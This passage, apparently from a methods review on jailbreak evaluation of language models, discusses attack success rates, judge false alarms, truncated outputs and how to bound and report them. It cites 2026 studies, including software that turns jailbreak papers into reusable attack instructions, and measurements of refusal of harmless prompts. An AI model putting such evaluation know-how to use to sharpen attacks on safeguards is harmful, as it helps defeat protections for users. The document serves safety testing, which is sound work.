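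He and colleagues also report the average number of calls used, counting the full budget for each failure. This is not the average number needed for a success, because nobody knows how many calls the failed prompts would have needed. In the 50-prompt example, the average is 440/50, or 8.8. Once the ASR is known, this average gives the same information as Talokar and colleagues' measure, because the two always add up to the budget plus the ASR (here, 8.8 + 1.4 = 10 + 0.2).

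Some attacks run out of tries before they reach the budget. An attack that consists of eight fixed prompts, each answered by greedy decoding, has no ninth try. Its failures are final rather than censored, so He and colleagues keep its ASR constant at higher budgets. Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also differ in total compute, since TAP needs a second model to write its prompts and best-of-N does not.

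### Stopping at the judge's first "success"

When one flagged response is enough to count a prompt as broken, every extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ harmless responses is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs ($f$ = 1%), a model that never produces harm would have an apparent ASR of 39.5% after 50 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. At 1,000 tries, an error rate of 0.1% would raise it to 63%. Projections to large budgets therefore include the judge's errors as well as the model's. Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of the system whose success they predict. For random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR at 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one of their judges and 88.0% with the other.

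In the 50-prompt example, a 1% error rate over roughly 430 harmless responses would produce about four false alarms, so about four of the ten successes could be false. If the judge wrongly flags the third response to a prompt, the evaluator stops and never samples the fourth to the tenth, one of which might have been harmful. The real outcome is then censored at the third try, but the log records a success. A second judge who rereads the log can reject the flagged response but cannot tell what the missing ones would have contained.

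These errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest ASR when a single flagged response counted as success. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. This correction is rough, because a prompt that produces one false alarm may still produce a real success later. The researchers found that evaluations became more reliable when they collected several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

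## How should an evaluation be run and reported so that cut-offs do not mislead?

Evaluators can prevent most problems with cut-off outputs by planning for them. They can choose a token cap that fits the responses, save the stop reasons, and set aside tokens to finish some of the cut-off outputs. They can then report whatever is still unknown as a range. Several papers from 2026 already do parts of this, but they are too few to establish how common each practice is.

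### What evaluators did in 2026

When cut-offs are rare, evaluators can keep the cut-off responses and repeat the analysis without them. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) gave each of eight models 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with serious symptoms plans to self-treat and asks about medication. Only four of the 12,000 responses reached the cap of 2,000 tokens, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model gave unsafe advice at some point in 97.2% of its conversations. Removing the four responses did not change this figure, and removing the four conversations containing them raised it to 97.4%.

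This check shows the effect of dropping the cut-off conversations, but not what the missing text would have added. Wang, Yu and Zhang's audit had the same weakness. Here, though, the worst case can be calculated. The percentages correspond to 486 unsafe conversations out of 500, and 483 out of the 496 left after the exclusion, so only one of the four excluded conversations contained no unsafe advice. If its missing text had contained some, the rate would have been 487 out of 500, or 97.4%.

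Excluding cut-offs is riskier when one model has many of them. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested formatting rather than safety, specifically whether nine models nest blocks correctly in Markdown, a simple markup language. It excluded every response that reached the 7,168-token cap. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 503 of its 4,179 responses (12.0%), Claude Sonnet 4 lost one and GPT-4o lost none. In the main part of the test, the cap cut off 26.1% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's responses to tasks in the programming language Go but 2.2% of those in Shell, so the exclusion also changed the mix of tasks behind its score. Lee and Kang left a tenth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, out of the comparison because it would have lost 19.2% of its responses.

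The exclusions leave part of the ranking uncertain. In the main part, 49.9% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's 1,895 finished responses had the right content but broken nesting. That rate would be about 44% if all 265 excluded responses were counted as correct, and about 56% if all were counted as broken. The rates for Qwen3-7B (48.1%) and Qwen3-32B (46.1%), which had few cut-offs, fall inside that range. Some of the excluded responses were endless repetitions of one character, so a higher cap would not have let all of them finish.

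In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained five versions of Gemma-4-12B and measured how often each refused 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 655 toxic prompts. A 200-token cap cut off 70.1% of the responses to the harmless prompts and 18.2% of those to the toxic ones. They then reran the test with a cap of 2,048 tokens on these five versions and five others trained for comparison. None of the 19,740 responses reached the new cap, and no refusal label changed.

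The labels could hardly have changed, because the refusal detector reads only the first 400 characters and every longer response began with the text of the short one. The rerun therefore confirms the refusal rates but, as Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge, gives no evidence about harm later in the responses. A rerun tests the effect of a cap only if the judge reads the added text.

Some papers also count the cases that have no verdict. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns jailbreak papers into reusable attack instructions. In one experiment, 1,490 of 1,960 planned tests succeeded, 271 failed, 151 had no clear verdict and 48 had no result. The paper reports a success rate of 76.0% among all planned tests and 84.6% among those with a verdict, as well as the share with a verdict, 89.8%. The first rate treats every unknown as a failure, so it is a lower bound.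 Counting every unknown as a success would give an upper bound of 86.2%.

Counts like these also show which comparisons hold whatever the missing verdicts would have been. Wu and colleagues compared their full method with a version that has no structured summary of the attack and a version that has no links to passages in the source paper. The success rate is between 87.5% and 91.0% for the full method, between 62.2% and 70.8% without the summary, and between 69.2% and 75.5% without the links. The full method therefore had the highest success rate in these tests, but the other two could be in either order.

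*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen text for harm or attacks. Some were general-purpose models whose providers run their own filters. When a provider's filter blocked a request, *BELLS-O* counted the block as a "harmful" verdict, which makes sense because the task was to detect harm. In a jailbreak test, the same block would count as a failed attack or a cut-off, depending on what the test is meant to measure.

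One evaluation excluded written refusals, truncated replies and unreadable replies, but reported the number of each. For gpt-oss-20b, these made up 19.7% of replies in the test on user requests, or about 224 refusals, 46 truncations and 6 unreadable replies per run. The results depended on how refusals were treated. On jailbreak prompts, the larger gpt-oss-120b detected 18.5 percentage points more attacks than gpt-oss-20b when refusals were excluded, and 11.1 points more when they counted as blocks.

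### Before the run

The evaluator should first state what quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate and decide whether later text can undo earlier harm. These choices determine which stops count as cut-offs and whether a harmful fragment can be given a final score without the rest of the output.

For each response, the log should include the stop reason as the provider returned it, the token count, the full text, the cap and the number of retries. Jamil and Schmitt saved most of this for every request. Listing the planned tests before the run also helps reveal requests that never produced a result, such as the 48 in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

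Stop reasons are hard to reconstruct afterwards. In one language study, the researchers had not logged them, so they had to infer 110 truncations from missing final punctuation. That rule misses responses cut off at the end of a sentence and wrongly flags finished responses that end with a line of code. It also works badly in Thai, which does not normally end sentences with a full stop.

Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak files did not store stop reasons either, so they treated empty replies from Claude models as filter blocks, which was consistent with their other tests. With a reasoning model, however, an empty reply can also mean that hidden reasoning used up the token cap.

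To choose the cap, the evaluator can run a pilot with a few hundred attack prompts per model and a very high limit, then measure the response lengths. If a 1,000-token cap would have cut off 10% of the responses and a 3,000-token cap 1%, the higher cap is better for estimating the unsafe completion probability. By the rule of three, if none of 300 pilot responses is longer than the chosen cap, the 95% upper limit on the share that the cap would cut off is about 1%.

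The pilot should cover every model and attack. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, the median response from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 577 words, while the longest of 1,500 responses from Grok 4.3 was 413 words. Lee and Kang chose their cap to fit Gemma-2-9B, the model with the smallest context window. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote much longer responses than the other two commercial models and had most of the cut-offs. Every model needs the same cap if the target is harm within $L$ tokens. If the target is the unsafe completion probability, a model that writes more can have a higher cap, because the aim is to let each response finish.

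To measure the effect of a cap, evaluators should change only the cap. Jamil and Schmitt had earlier collected responses with settings that differed between models. When they repeated the collection with uniform settings, the share of conversations with unsafe advice fell by 15.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 for Grok 4.3. They had changed both the decoding settings and the output limits, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the limits. Opoku and Banahene's mathematics rerun had a similar problem.

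### After the run

An overall cut-off rate can hide a large problem in one model, so the evaluator should tabulate cut-offs by model, attack and stop reason. In Lee and Kang's test, the cap cut off only 608 responses (1.6% of the total), but 503 of them came from Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The evaluator can then resume the cut-off responses, or a sample of them, from the saved text. If later text cannot undo harm, the evaluator needs to resume only the responses that show no harm so far. If the model cannot resume partial text but uses greedy decoding, the evaluator can rerun the prompt with a higher cap and check that the new response begins with the old one, as it did in all of Lyu and Rahmani's reruns. If the model cannot resume partial text and samples at random, the evaluator should instead run a random sample of all the prompts with the higher cap.

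Resumed responses also need a limit, with bounds for those that still do not finish and a separate count of loops.

### What resuming costs

Suppose 250 of 1,000 responses reach a 512-token cap without visible harm. Resuming one of them to 4,096 tokens takes up to 3,584 more tokens, so resuming all 250 takes up to

$$250 \times 3{,}584 = 896{,}000$$

tokens. Resuming a random 50 takes up to 179,200. These are maximums, because many responses will end sooner.

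The saving comes with a wider interval. Suppose 200 of the other 750 responses are harmful and 40% of the cut-off ones would turn harmful, so the true rate is 30%. The table shows the 95% interval for each choice, assuming the estimate is also 30% and the responses are independent.

| Responses resumed | Extra tokens, at most | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Bounds of 20% to 45%, before chance variation |
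| 50 | 179,200 | 25.8% to 34.2% |
| 100 | 358,400 | 26.6% to 33.4% |
| 250 | 896,000 | 27.2% to 32.8% |

The first 50 responses provide most of the benefit. The other 200 take four times as much work and narrow the interval by less than 3 points.

A high cap from the start would produce no more text than resuming every cut-off response, because a response that ends at token 300 is the same length under any cap above 300. It would also avoid feeding the partial text back to the model. Resuming only a sample takes less compute than either, and is the only one of these options that suits a tight budget.

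The extra tokens can be a small part of the total. Wu and colleagues' experiment used about 74,000 tokens per planned test, of which 95% went on writing the attack prompts and less than 3% on the exchange with the target model. In the example above, resuming all 250 responses adds at most 896 tokens per test on average, which would have raised token use in a test like theirs by about 1.2%. For an evaluation that uses ready-made prompts, the same 896 tokens could more than double token use.

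### When the effort is not worth it

If 1% of responses are cut off, how an evaluator handles them can change the harmfulness rate by at most one percentage point. The evaluator can then report the worst-case bounds without completing the responses.

The 1% must be a share of whatever the rate counts. The four cut-off responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.27% of its responses but affected 0.8% of its conversations. The difference is much larger when each prompt gets many tries and one success is enough to count it as broken. If 1% of responses are cut off at random and each prompt gets 100 tries, about 63% of prompts will have at least one cut-off response. The bounds on the share of prompts broken could then be far more than one percentage point apart.

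When 1% of outputs are cut off, the harm rate is uncertain by up to one percentage point, which matters more when harm is rare. A rate of 0.5% could really be 1.5%, three times as high. If two models each have 1% of their outputs cut off, the bounds on the difference between their rates are two points apart.

Other errors may deserve attention before cut-offs do. Jamil and Schmitt had two physicians label 400 of the conversations from all eight models. By the physicians' agreed labels, 70.5% contained unsafe advice, compared with 66.0% by the automated judge's labels. This 4.5-point gap is many times larger than the 0.2 points that the missing text could have added to Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate.

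### A model results table

The figures in this table are invented. Two models each answer 500 different prompts under each of two attacks. The target is the unsafe completion probability, and the token cap caused all the cut-offs. The bounds reflect only what the evaluator knew before resuming any responses.

| Model and attack | Visibly harmful | Safe ending | Cut off, no harm so far | Bounds | Resumed | Turned harmful | Estimate (95% interval) |
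|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, role-play | 90 | 400 | 10 | 18.0–20.0% | 10 | 4 | 18.8% (15.4–22.2%) |
| A, translation | 60 | 340 | 100 | 12.0–32.0% | 50 | 20 | 20.0% (16.0–24.0%) |
| B, role-play | 110 | 385 | 5 | 22.0–23.0% | 5 | 1 | 22.2% (18.6–25.8%) |
| B, translation | 95 | 365 | 40 | 19.0–27.0% | 40 | 10 | 21.0% (17.4–24.6%) |

If cut-offs counted as safe, model A would look much safer than model B under the translation attack (12.0% harmful against 19.0%). Scoring the resumed responses reduces the gap to one percentage point, well within chance variation. The evaluator resumed only 50 of model A's 100 cut-off responses, so each of the 20 that turned harmful counts twice.

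The extra work was barely necessary for the role-play rows, because their bounds are at most two points apart. Their intervals are wide because each row has only 500 responses, so narrowing them would take more prompts rather than more tokens per response.

If a filter had caused some of the cut-offs, those would need a separate column, with their own continuation sample or bounds. The table's caption should give the target quantity, the original cap, the limit for resumed responses, the judge and the definition of harm.
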